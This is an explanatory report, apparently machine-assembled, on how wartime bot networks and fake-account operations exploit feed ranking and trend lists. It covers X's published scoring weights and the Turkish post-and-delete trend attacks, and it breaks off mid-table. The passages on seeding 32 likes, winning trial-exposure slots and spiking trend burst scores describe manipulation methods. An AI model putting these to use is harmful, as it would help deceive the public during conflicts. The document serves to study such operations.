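# How bot networks and coordinated fake accounts exploit recommendation and ranking algorithms in wartime

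## Who runs fake accounts in wartime, and what counts as one

Fake accounts are social media accounts whose operators hide or invent who they are. In wartime, armies, intelligence services, hired firms and private supporters run them to spread one side's version of events and make it look more popular than it is. Popularity is worth faking because the software that chooses which posts each user sees on Facebook, X, TikTok and similar platforms relies partly on engagement, meaning the likes, replies, reposts and viewing time a post has already drawn. A group of accounts controlled by one operator can supply some of that engagement.

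Evidence that fake accounts were active in a war doesn't establish that they changed what real people saw. The *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a Russian network built around an invented think tank, with AI-generated analysts who spoke to camera and about $6,400 of advertising. Only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages. *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism and disinformation, covers two networks on X of roughly twenty accounts each. Their posts drew more than a billion views in the first month of the 2026 Iran war. That figure doesn't measure how many people were persuaded, and some of the views may not have come from people.

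### Bots, personas and operations

A bot is an account whose posts come wholly or largely from software. *Exploring social bots* (2024) collects earlier definitions, some of which cover any account under software control, while others require the account to imitate a person. The paper itself defines a bot as an account "automated enough to produce content and/or interact with other accounts". There is no agreed threshold for "enough". Scheduling a week of posts in advance is automation, for example, but few people would call that account a bot.

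A persona is an account with an invented identity, including a name, face, home town and hobbies. A person or software may run it, or the two may alternate. *Trollfare* (Doroshenko and Lukito, 2021), a study of Russian accounts that posted about Ukraine, uses the older term "sock puppet" for a persona with a human operator. Journalists tend to call the operators trolls.

In this report, an influence operation is an organised, covert effort to change what an audience believes or does. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) compared platforms' definitions in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* and found that they differ. In 2018, Twitter used the term "information operation" only for manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. TikTok's 2023 definition does not require this attribution, and it lists "influencing parts of an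 armed conflict" among the possible goals.

The most common term is coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook introduced it in July 2018, while announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake accounts for the Kremlin. It meant groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A year later the company added that fake accounts had to be central to the operation. Under Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, false identities must be central and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that they mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but on its security pages it still describes the behaviour as an effort to manipulate debate "for a strategic goal", which is the sense that fits wartime use.

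Whether an account counts as fake does not depend on whether its posts are true. Gleicher (2019), writing as Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, explained that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from a genuine account. For example, a pensioner in Lyon can complain about the cost of a war, but the same complaint breaks the rules if it comes from someone in another country pretending to be a pensioner in Lyon.

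The definition leaves out harm that real people organise under their own names, which Facebook had to cover with a separate rule in 2021. It also depends on evidence that the company mostly keeps private. In *Russian trolls speaking Russian*, Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka (2020) analysed the accounts that Twitter had tied to the Internet Research Agency. They noted that Twitter's method of identifying the accounts was unclear, and assumed that the list was right.

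### Automated, coordinated, deceptive

"Bots", "coordinated accounts" and "fake accounts" differ in meaning, though news reports often treat them as synonyms. An account is automated if software does the posting, coordinated if it acts together with other accounts, and deceptive if it misrepresents who or what is behind it. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) argues that coordination and deception can occur separately, since activists can coordinate without faking anything and a person with one false account can deceive without coordinating with anyone. Four cases show how the three properties combine.

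| Case | Automated | Coordinated | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared news bot | Yes | No | No |
| Volunteer hashtag drive | No | Yes | No, if people post as themselves |
| Paid staff running invented people | Partly at most | Yes | Yes, about identity |
| Automated repost network | Yes | Yes | Yes, about popularity and usually identity |

Many bots do harmless work such as gathering headlines or answering customers, as *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) points out, and an account openly labelled as a bot misleads nobody. But operators can also imitate news services to deceive people. The Internet Research Agency ran a site called ColdWar 2.0 that posed as a news organisation, with matching Twitter accounts in Russian and English.

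A volunteer hashtag drive is harder to classify because from outside it can look just like a fake one. In April 2026, the social media analysis firm Graphika (2026) described accounts on X and Instagram that supported the Iranian government and pushed hashtags such as #ToTheDeathForIran with identical content. The identical content shows that the accounts were coordinated, but not whether they belonged to sincere supporters, government staff or a mixture. Researchers have had only limited success at separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, so evidence that accounts acted together does not prove that anything was faked.

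The Internet Research Agency is the best-documented case of paid staff running fake accounts. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, drawing on press interviews with former employees, described some 400 people working twelve-hour shifts in 2015. Each morning they received themes to cover and the conclusions their comments should reach. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts per shift. The non-political posts, about cakes or favourite songs, made the personas believable. Comments made up most of the output by count, and this engagement came from other staff rather than an outside audience.

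Automated repost networks do the same work without staff working in shifts. In 2026 Meta removed a network from Israel with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It was apparently a business with several clients. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments on the main accounts' posts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". In a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one cluster of accounts posted identical messages within moments of each other, which Meta took as a sign of scripting.

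If every account in such a network were correctly labeled as a bot, readers would know who was posting, but software that counts reposts would still register interest that did not exist. It therefore helps to distinguish deceiving readers about who is posting from inflating the popularity that software measures. Meta has a separate rule for the second problem. Under its *Inauthentic sharing* guideline, it reduces the distribution of posts that many seemingly unrelated Pages or fake accounts share at high rates.

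An account can be both a persona and a bot, so real operations do not fit within one row of the table. Vesselkov and colleagues found that the Internet Research Agency's accounts tweeted in regular rhythms, following three successive patterns, and inferred that the staff used automation tools.

### Operators and what they want

Some operators are military or intelligence units. Stanford University's *Potemkin Pages & Personas* examines Pages from 2014 to 2019 that Facebook attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an assessment by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, that the Israeli government or a subcontractor it closely supervised was running an operation against Iran.

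State media operate openly, so their channels are not fake accounts, but they supply much of what fake accounts share. The Internet Research Agency's tweets about Ukraine shared the state news agency RIA Novosti more than any other source, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian dep't at Russian troll factory exploded after MH17 crash* (2019). Tuquero (2026), reporting for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found Iran using state-affiliated channels alongside inauthentic accounts.

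Governments can distance themselves from fake accounts by using contractors to run them. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin catering contracts, funded and directed the Internet Research Agency. In its 2026 report, Meta named two organizations that have since done similar work, the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and ANO Dialog, a non-profit that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. There can also be more intermediaries, as in a network in France and Spain that Meta traced to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals.

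Other fake accounts are run by volunteers, or by people whose motives nobody has established. Meta linked the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria, which argued for supporting Ukraine's military, to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, and named no government. ISD found Iranian embassies sharing posts from one of the two pro-Iranian networks it studied, but found no further evidence that a state ran either, and could not tell whether the operators wanted to help Iran or to make money. Showing that a pro-Iranian account has an Iranian operator requires evidence beyond the account's content.

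Meta's running tally of coordinated inauthentic behaviour includes networks from 81 countries, led by Russia with 53, Iran with 41 and China with 14. It covers only networks that Meta found on its own platforms and chose to disclose. A network may have ten accounts or a thousand, and one that comes from Russia does not always work for the Russian state.

The aims in wartime fall under four heads, and one operator may pursue several at once.

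- Home morale. Of 163 hashtag campaigns that Vesselkov and colleagues found in the Agency's Russian-language tweets, 48 praised Russia or Vladimir Putin, more than attacked Ukraine (43). The Iranian unity hashtags of 2026 belong here too.
- Enemy morale. A network tied to the Social Design Agency played on war fatigue in Ukraine and attacked President Zelenskyy. The Israeli for-hire network posted anti-government messages aimed at Iran, and accounts supporting the Iranian government mocked the American rescue of two downed pilots in April 2026 as a failure.
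- Opinion in third countries. The network from Ukraine and Bulgaria addressed Americans, Germans, Italians and others in their own languages. An Iranian one posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates in Africa, and argued against closer ties with Israel.
- Occupied populations. Evidence here is thin. Kyiv Post's *How Russia's troll factory tried to influence Ukrainians* reports that the Agency's posting hit a new high on 17 and 18 March 2014, as Russia annexed Crimea. The timing shows interest in the territory; it does not show that Crimeans were the intended readers.

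### Why war suits manipulation

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. The aftermath shows most of the reasons fake account operations work well in wartime.

The crash immediately produced one of the three largest spikes of that year in Twitter and Facebook posts about Ukraine, alongside the flight of President Yanukovych and the annexation of Crimea. Within hours, Russian media had offered a plot against Putin, a CIA operation, a bomb on board and a Ukrainian fighter jet as explanations. An international investigation did not publish its finding that the missile system had come from Russia until September 2016, more than two years later. The Senate committee cited research suggesting that people hold on to the first thing they hear about a divisive subject, which gives an advantage to whoever speaks first, even if they are wrong. The false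 stories do not seem to have needed to agree with each other. Among the Agency's tweets that presented false news about the crash, half blamed a Ukrainian air-to-air missile and 23% blamed a missile from the ground.

The topic also moved fast enough for a small group to crowd into it. Between 18 and 20 July, 327 of the Agency's accounts used three hashtags blaming Kyiv about 66,000 times, or roughly 200 times per account. Vesselkov and colleagues judged that around 68% of the Agency's tweets with MH17 hashtags probably served only to push the hashtag itself, which is more an attempt to get it into trend lists than to argue with anyone.

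It is unclear whether this worked. An earlier study by Golovchenko and colleagues, cited by Vesselkov and colleagues, found that accounts resembling ordinary citizens accounted for most of the spread of both pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian tweets about the crash. The study did not check how many of those accounts were run by trolls.

Operators can prepare for the next such moment by keeping accounts ready. The Jerusalem Post reported on a set of personas, mostly posing as women in Britain and Ireland, that had been posting about Scottish independence and Irish reunification. Within 24 hours of the first strikes on Iran in 2026, they were posting Iranian propaganda. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, relays a similar observation from the European Digital Media Observatory, a fact-checking and research network, about pro-Russian accounts that were inactive until 24 February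 2022 and then became extremely active. The Observatory thought bots or coordination were the likely explanation. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the personas, because a real person who returned to a neglected Twitter account because of the invasion would show much the same pattern.

### From 2014 to 2026

- **2014:** The Internet Research Agency, registered the year before, turned its accounts on Ukraine after the revolution in Kyiv, through the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the Donbas.
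- **2018:** Twitter began publishing the Agency's tweets, eventually more than nine million of them from 3,843 accounts, which gave outside researchers their first large body of confirmed material.
- **2022:** Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Meta first reported on Doppelganger, the campaign of imitation websites that it still calls Russia's most persistent.
- **2023:** The Agency shut down, and in October the war in Gaza drew state media and covert accounts from countries that were not fighting in it.
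- **June 2025:** Israel and Iran went to war directly, and, as Graphika's *Everything Everywhere All at Once* recounts, Iranian state media, inauthentic accounts and hacker groups spread the same narratives after a slow start.
- **February 2026:** The United States and Israel struck Iran on the 28th, and within three weeks Graphika had found 26 accounts on X, probably part of the Chinese operation known as Spamouflage, posting about the war as well.

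## How feeds rank posts and which inputs fake accounts can supply

The software that picks the posts in a feed, called a recommender, works in stages because scoring every recent post for every user would take too long. It retrieves a small pool of candidates, filters out the unsuitable ones, scores the rest and puts them in order. Fake accounts can influence some of these stages far more easily than others.

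X is the best-documented example. It is the only major social network to have published any of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

### What X has published and what it has withheld

Twitter, now X, first released ranking code in March 2023. The release included a formula for predicted engagement and the weights used in it, which no major platform had published before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, listed key parameters, the trained models and the data among the missing items.

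X published the code of a new system on 20 January 2026. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised a new release every four weeks. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, does most of the ranking in this system. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency.

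In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders could run, with a small trained model. Its notes gave the scoring formula but not the weights X used. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that X published the weights on 13 August, along with its filtering rules and the code for training the model.

X has published the weights in its scoring formula, a few dozen numbers in a configuration file, but not the far more numerous weights that its production model learned in training. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists other omissions, including the instructions for X's content classifiers, the way X compiles each user's history and several cut-off values. X supplied synthetic data for experiments instead of real users' records. Outsiders can therefore see how X combines its predictions, but they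 can't reproduce the predictions or confirm that X runs the published code. They also can't tell whether X removes bots' likes from its training data, which would matter a great deal for fake engagement.

The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the code from early December, the X user Mick found that the weight for a tap on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and the weight for a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The figures below are a snapshot from August.

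### From retrieval to the finished feed

X retrieves candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows (in-network) and from posts by everyone else (out-of-network). It keeps the in-network posts in memory and can look them up almost instantly.

X uses two neural networks to find those. One turns a user's profile and recent engagement into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. Suppose each list had just two numbers, one for football and one for military news. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a match report at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A post about air defence at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18, so the match report ranks higher. Real lists are much longer (256 numbers in the small model from May), and their entries have no such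 clear meanings, because the system learns them from which users engaged with which posts.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from authors the user has blocked or muted.

The transformer then scores each remaining post by estimating how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, replying to, reposting or reporting it. X's May notes list fifteen such actions. The model processes each post with the user's history but separately from the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which posts it competes with.

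*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another AI-assisted reading, traced several subsequent adjustments through the August code. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep at least 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Another step spaces out similar posts. The ranking selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates. Final safety checks remove some of those, and 35 reach the feed.

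The penalty for repetition applies to each author separately, so ten accounts that each post the same message once would presumably avoid it, though the step that separates similar posts should catch some of them. X has also written a rule that would show only the highest-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, but according to Mick it was still switched off in early December.

### The scoring formula, with an example

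X's formula for combining the predictions is short:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as likes and replies have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post ranks lower in a user's feed if that user seems likely to report it.

People still quote the weights Twitter published in 2023, though they are out of date. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. *Understanding the X Algorithm*, from Tweet Hunter, a company that sells tools for growing an audience, gives −74 for a negative reaction such as a block or mute and −369 for a report. The example below uses invented probabilities for two posts that are candidates for the same user's feed, and it leaves out the formula's other terms.

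| Action | Weight (2023) | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| Negative reaction | −74 | 0.001 | −0.074 | 0.001 | −0.074 |
| Report | −369 | 0.0001 | −0.037 | 0.0001 | −0.037 |
| **Score** | | | **0.164** | | **0.059** |

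Post A ranks well above post B because the user is four times as likely to like or repost it. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a reply to post B instead of 1%, the reply term doubles to 0.270 and the post's score rises to 0.194. Post B then moves ahead, because one extra reply per hundred viewers adds more to the score than fifteen extra likes and three extra reposts.

Post A would still rank above post B under the August 2026 weights. A reply then counted 5, "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234, while likes and reposts had the same weights as in 2023. If "not interested" replaces the old negative reaction, post A scores 0.123 and post B, even with the higher reply rate, only 0.068. Post B would need a predicted reply rate of about 3.1% to match post A, compared with 1.8% under the old weights. Provoking replies still raises a post's score, but by less than it did, and X has begun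 to label posts that try to provoke them.

This sum includes only predictions about one viewer, not counts of likes, replies or reposts, so a thousand fake replies add nothing directly to a post's score. They help only if they get the post into the pool of candidates or change what the model predicts for real people.

### Likes that get a post into the pool

Like counts affect retrieval. In the December 2026 code, Mick found that a post gained one more way to reach strangers with its first like and another with its 32nd.

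A small network can supply 32 likes, so it appears able to get a post into the pool this way. This is an inference from the code rather than a measured result, and X may discount likes from accounts it distrusts. The gain is also limited, because the post then has to compete with hundreds or thousands of others on predictions about a viewer whom the network doesn't control.

Fake reposts appear to have lost more of their value. Mick reports that X's default feed, For You, excludes reposts by accounts a user doesn't follow. A bot's repost can therefore appear only to the bot's followers, with its score cut by 25%. If most of those followers are other bots, few real people see it. Repost networks like those described in the previous section are poorly suited to this part of X's system because it doesn't count reposts.

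### Learned similarity and training data

Retrieval depends on lists of numbers derived from recorded behaviour, which fake accounts can produce. The clearest example is SimClusters, an older Twitter tool that X still uses for retrieval. It sorts accounts into communities by whom they follow, and places a post near the communities whose members like it. If it sorted fake accounts among Polish football fans, for example, likes from those accounts would move a post towards real fans.

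The kind of fake account therefore matters more than the number. A persona that follows and likes the same things as ordinary people in the target country might help a post reach that audience. The Internet Research Agency's posts about cakes and favourite songs may have had this side effect. Bots that engage only with each other would end up in a community of their own, and the system would mostly recommend their posts to one another. This could help explain why so many networks with hundreds of accounts reach almost nobody. Both effects are deductions from the system's design, and nothing X has published shows how often either occurs.

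Fake engagement can also affect ranking more slowly, through training data. The transformer learned its predictions from past engagement. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, argues that the model therefore learned to treat posts that draw many likes, replies and reposts as interesting to other people, even when the reactions come from anger. If bots supplied some of those reactions, the model learned from them too. For example, thousands of fake replies to posts blaming one side for an air strike could train it to predict more replies to similar posts.

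In theory, the 2026 design leaves more room for this than the 2023 one did. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most fixed rules from the system, so that relevance depends almost entirely on learned patterns. One network's engagement would still be a tiny share of what X records. Its influence would probably be greatest on subjects that few genuine users discuss, such as a little-known town that the front line has just reached. Outsiders cannot measure the effect without the training data.

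### What a real follower is worth

The August code gives several advantages to posts from accounts that a user follows. They enter the pool through the in-network source, which doesn't require a similarity search or a minimum number of likes. Original posts also avoid the 25% discount. X applies 26 extra safety checks to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Some of those checks use a spam classifier that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this produces more false positives.

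The benefit grows if the two accounts follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X then adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. With the same predictions for post B in the example, including its 2% chance of a reply, the August weights give it a score of 0.068 × 0.75 = 0.051 for a viewer who doesn't follow the author. The score for a viewer in a mutual follow is 0.368, about seven times as high.

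Bots can't supply this input for real viewers, so an operator who wants it has to persuade real people to follow a fake account, preferably one that follows them too. On these numbers, persuading one real person does more for a post in that person's feed than any number of purchased likes, which may explain why some operators put so much effort into likeable personas.

### Mass reports

Coordinated accounts can also try to push an opponent's post down by reporting it. When the August weights came out, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. If that were true, a few dozen accounts could push almost any post far down the feed.

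X added an explanation to the code the next day. The weight of −234 multiplies the predicted chance that a given viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. People report posts less than a thousandth as often as they like them, so the weight has to be large for reports to affect the score noticeably. If the chance of a like is 10% and the chance of a report is a thousandth of that, 0.01%, the like adds 0.05 to the score (at a weight of 0.5) and the report subtracts 0.023.

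According to Antipov, X describes two further limits on reports in its comments on the code. A report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it. It also counts for ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat, opens the post directly and reports it should have little effect. But Social Media Today says the penalty applies only to the viewer who reports. X's description seems more reliable, since a model that learns from reports will also adjust its recommendations to similar users.

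Outside the ranking formula, reports may also feed into moderation, where a spam label can remove a post from the feeds of everyone except the author's followers. The published code doesn't show how many reports, or whose, would trigger a label. Mass reporting is probably now a poor way to lower a post's score, but it could still get a post labelled or an account suspended.

### Trial exposure for new accounts

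A recommender that learns from past engagement has no such data for new accounts. Platforms therefore show unknown posts to some users and measure how they respond. This helps genuine newcomers as well as operators of fake accounts who are starting again after a takedown.

The trial on X is small. In the August code, authors with fewer than 1,000 followers were eligible if the post was less than a day old and had fewer than 1,000 views. The system could lift one such post to about 15th or 16th place in a user's feed. By December the limit had risen to 50,000 followers, according to Mick, and the trial ended after two hours or 200 views. X had also restricted it to viewers who read the post's language, and early likes helped decide which post got the place. Fake accounts can supply those likes, so they could probably win some of these places for their own side's posts. After that, the post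 needs a response from the real people who see it.

TikTok relies much more heavily on trials. In a 2020 explanation of its feed, the company wrote that an account's follower count and earlier successes were not direct factors in recommendations. TikTok is usually described as showing each new video to a small group of viewers, then to more people if enough of the first group watch to the end or react. A new account can therefore reach a large audience without first gaining followers, which matters for the TikTok accounts aimed at Ukraine covered in the next section. It also makes follower counts on TikTok a poor guide to how many people a network reached.

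This kind of trial is harder to rig than a count, as long as the platform picks the viewers. A network with 500 accounts can't ensure that any of them will be in the test group for a particular video. But it can post many videos and let real viewers pick out the few that catch on.

### Trend lists and the Turkish fake trends

Unlike a feed, a trend list is often the same for everyone in a country. It shows topics that many people have suddenly started posting about. If it ranked topics by volume alone, the same football clubs and pop stars would fill it every day. Twitter therefore favoured topics that had just become popular over ones that had been popular for some time.

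In simplified form, a burst score divides a topic's current number of posts by its usual number. A club that normally gets 2,000 posts in ten minutes and now gets 2,400 scores 1.2. A new slogan has a usual number near zero, so 300 posts in ten minutes give it an enormous score. Real systems presumably also require a minimum volume. Even so, a network can produce a high score at will by publishing a few hundred simultaneous posts containing a phrase that no one else is using.

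The clearest measured case of fake accounts exploiting a ranking rule comes from Turkey, in peacetime. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), by Elmas and colleagues, describes how one operator used a large set of accounts to make a chosen keyword trend. At roughly the same moment, each account posted a single tweet containing the keyword and enough filler text to get past the spam filters, then quickly deleted it. The keyword reached the trend list anyway and stayed there after the tweets were deleted, so most of the evidence was gone by the time users noticed the trend.

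The researchers noticed fake trends advertising a service that they suspected of hijacking its users' accounts, so they signed up one of their own accounts to find out. The account began to post and delete tweets with keywords that were about to trend. Some of the accounts in these attacks therefore belonged to real people, who may not have known what their accounts were doing.

Elmas and colleagues detected more than 19,000 fake trends, promoted by more than 108,000 accounts, and estimated that such trends made up at least 20% of the top ten trends worldwide. Studies of fake accounts usually count the accounts' posts, but this one measured a change in what the platform displayed to everyone. It doesn't show how many people clicked on the trends or believed them.

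The attacks continued for years. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes how a Turkish phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" reached the worldwide trends on 15 February 2023 after a single abnormal spike of activity. Turkey was the only individual country where it trended. According to the study, operators also reused the same accounts in later attacks, so removing the accounts after the first attack would have prevented some of the later ones.

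It's unclear whether the method would still work in late 2026. The code that X describes in its notes builds the For You feed, and analyses of it don't explain how X compiles its trend lists. None of the 31 scores Mick found in the December code takes hashtags into account, so they don't help a post in the feed itself. If hashtag campaigns still gain an audience on X, they probably do so through the trend list, through search, or because real users start using the hashtags.

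## Reposts, hashtags and new TikTok accounts in the war in Ukraine

On 2 and 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, #IStandWithRussia was one of the top trending hashtags on Twitter, and #IStandWithPutin was also trending. Anyone who opened the trend list could see them, so Twitter's ranking gave these slogans extra exposure. Two research groups tried to work out what part bots played, but Twitter hadn't yet published any ranking code, and neither group could see what appeared in users' feeds.

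### Five million tweets in two weeks

*#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (Smart, Watt and colleagues, 2022) covers every tweet, repost, quote and reply that contained any of 12 hashtags between 23 February and 8 March 2022, about 5.2 million posts. The hashtags were StandWithPutin, StandWithRussia, SupportRussia, StandWithUkraine, StandWithZelenskyy and SupportUkraine, each with and without an "I" in front. The researchers chose them because they trended most among the hashtags that clearly belonged to one side. The sample therefore leaves out posts about the war that didn't declare a side in a hashtag.

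The researchers assigned each account to the side whose hashtags it used more. About 90% of accounts were pro-Ukrainian, 7% were pro-Russian and 3% were balanced. This method counts a tweet as support for Putin even if it uses #IStandWithPutin only to mock the hashtag, so the real pro-Russian share was probably smaller.

The study is best known for the estimate that bots wrote 60 to 80 per cent of the tweets. Joshua Watt, one of the two lead researchers, gave that figure in the University of Adelaide press release *Bots manipulate public opinion in Russia-Ukraine conflict*, but it doesn't appear in the paper.

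The paper counts accounts instead. The researchers took a random sample of about a quarter of the accounts that had tweeted in English and ran Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks. Botometer gives separate scores for six types of bot, such as spammers, fake followers and a catch-all "other". The researchers labelled an account a bot if its highest score was above 0.43, which gave 256,243 bots among 474,625 accounts, or 54%. To have written 60% to 80% of the tweets, those accounts would have had to post between 1.3 and 3.4 times as often as the others, which is plausible.

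The 54% figure is uncertain. Three-quarters of these bots fell into the "other" category, and an account counted as a bot if any one of its six scores passed the cut-off. On Botometer's overall score, the median was 0.36 for pro-Russian accounts and 0.34 for pro-Ukrainian ones, so applying the same cut-off to that score would have classified fewer than half of the accounts on either side as bots.

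Pro-Russian hashtags surged on 2 March, the day Russia captured Kherson. The average bot score of active pro-Russian accounts rose from 0.535 to 0.593 that day, while the pro-Ukrainian average fell slightly. Smart and colleagues concluded that bots had probably made the hashtags trend, but they inferred this from the timing and a modest change in an average. Their conclusion is consistent with Twitter's removal on 4 March of more than 100 accounts that had pushed #IStandWithPutin, for which it cited its rules on spam and manipulation.

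### Did the bots influence people?

To find out, the researchers measured how well one group's earlier tweets predicted the wording of another group's later ones. At each point in the second group's text, they looked for the shortest run of words that the first group had not already used. Long runs mean that the second group repeats a lot of the first group's language. In simplified form, the calculation is:

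unpredictability = (words in target text × log₂ of words in source text) ÷ sum of run lengths

Suppose the source group has written 1,024 words, so the logarithm is 10, and the target group has written 10 words. If the source has used none of the target's words, every run has length 1, the run lengths add up to 10 and the result is 10. If the runs average four words, the result falls to 2.5. The researchers made this comparison in both directions for every pair of groups and treated the difference as a net flow of information. They then shuffled the group labels to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

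The largest flows came from pro-Russian accounts that Botometer had not labelled as bots and went to pro-Ukrainian and balanced accounts, among others. Pro-Ukrainian bots had a significant flow into pro-Ukrainian accounts that weren't bots, but few other flows from bots to non-bots were significant. Smart and colleagues concluded that bot-like accounts did not generally influence other accounts.

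Even a strong flow wouldn't show persuasion, because people also repeat a slogan when they argue against it, and two groups that read the same news will use the same words, one a little after the other.

The researchers also tested for Granger causality, meaning whether bot activity over the previous 12 hours improved forecasts of the words people used, compared with forecasts based only on those words' past use. Activity by "self-declared" bots, another of Botometer's types, predicted more words such as "president" and "government", most strongly after five hours, and more words of fear and worry after seven. This doesn't establish a cause, since news of an attack could set off bots at once and worried tweets later. The word counts also included the bots' own English tweets. Bot activity and the positivity of other accounts' tweets each predicted the other, and the researchers acknowledged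 that something else might be driving both.

The press release goes further and says that bots affected discussions of whether to flee Ukraine or stay. The evidence is a rise in words about movement in English-language tweets, but people in Kharkiv who were deciding whether to leave presumably discussed it in Ukrainian or Russian.

### Who reposted whom

Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2022), in *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, focused on pro-Russian messages from February to July 2022. They searched for four hashtags supporting Russia or Putin, then discarded messages from Western news outlets and any that also carried a hashtag such as #StopPutinNow. This left 349,455 messages from 132,131 accounts. Two-thirds of the messages were posted from 2 to 4 March.

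The study started from #IStandWithRussia because the hashtag had trended, so it is a good record of a campaign that reached the trend list, but it can't show how often such campaigns fail.

Geissler and colleagues used Botometer with a cut-off of 0.5 and classified 20.28% of the accounts as bots. These accounts were newer on average than the human ones, and their creation dates peaked around 24 February, the day of the invasion. The researchers see this as a sign of planning. Operators may well have opened accounts for the war, but ordinary people presumably also joined Twitter to follow it, and Botometer may score an account with little history as more automated than it is.

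Bots wrote 21% of the original tweets and made 26% of the reposts, and the average bot reposted about 1.4 times as often as the average human. Bots mainly reposted messages by humans. Humans rarely reposted bots, although earlier research on low-credibility news found that they often did. This evidence suggests that the bots amplified messages real supporters had already written, rather than persuading people to pass on the bots' own messages.

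That volume could still have mattered, because a trend list responds to a sudden rise in posts even if nobody shares the bots' tweets. Geissler and colleagues suggest that the purpose was to make hashtags trend, though they didn't test whether the hashtags would have trended without the bots. They might have, since the busiest day, 3 March, had 103,772 messages, and taking away a quarter leaves about 78,000. Bots could have made more difference in the first hours, when there were fewer genuine posts.

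According to the paper, the messages reached about 14.4 million users. This is the number of different accounts that followed at least one of the messages' authors, so it measures a potential audience. It is unknown how many of those people saw a message.

### The countries that abstained

The surge on 2 March also coincided with a UN General Assembly vote on a resolution deploring the invasion. The resolution passed by 141 votes to 5. India, Pakistan and South Africa were among the 35 countries that abstained. Around 42% of that day's pro-Russian messages came from India. Over the whole period, bots made up 20.3% of the accounts in abstaining countries, compared with 16.6% in countries that supported the resolution and 14.9% in those that opposed it. Geissler and colleagues concluded that the campaign had targeted the abstainers.

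The figures for individual countries fit this less well. Bots made up 24.2% of pro-Russian accounts in India, but 23.9% in the United States, which voted for the resolution, and only 10.2% in South Africa. In a smaller sample of pro-Ukrainian accounts in India, the share was higher still, 28.57%. India's high share may therefore have more to do with how Botometer scores Indian accounts, or with bots in India generally, than with a Russian campaign. The locations are also uncertain, since most came from what users had written in their profiles or from where their followers seemed to live.

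Smart and colleagues linked the surge to the fall of Kherson, and Geissler and colleagues linked it to the UN vote. Both events happened on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right either.

Bots supported Ukraine as well. For comparison, Geissler and colleagues collected 9.8 million pro-Ukrainian messages from 2.1 million accounts and classified 14.25% of the accounts they scored as bots. If the scored accounts were typical, there were roughly 296,000 pro-Ukrainian bots and 27,000 pro-Russian ones. Pro-Ukrainian tweets received about twice as many likes and reposts on average as pro-Russian ones. Neither study established who ran the bots on either side.

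### Why one study found so many more bots

The two studies reported headline figures of 60 to 80 per cent and 20 per cent, even though they used the same program on the same platform and most of the pro-Russian messages in their data came from the same few days.

| | Smart and colleagues | Geissler and colleagues |
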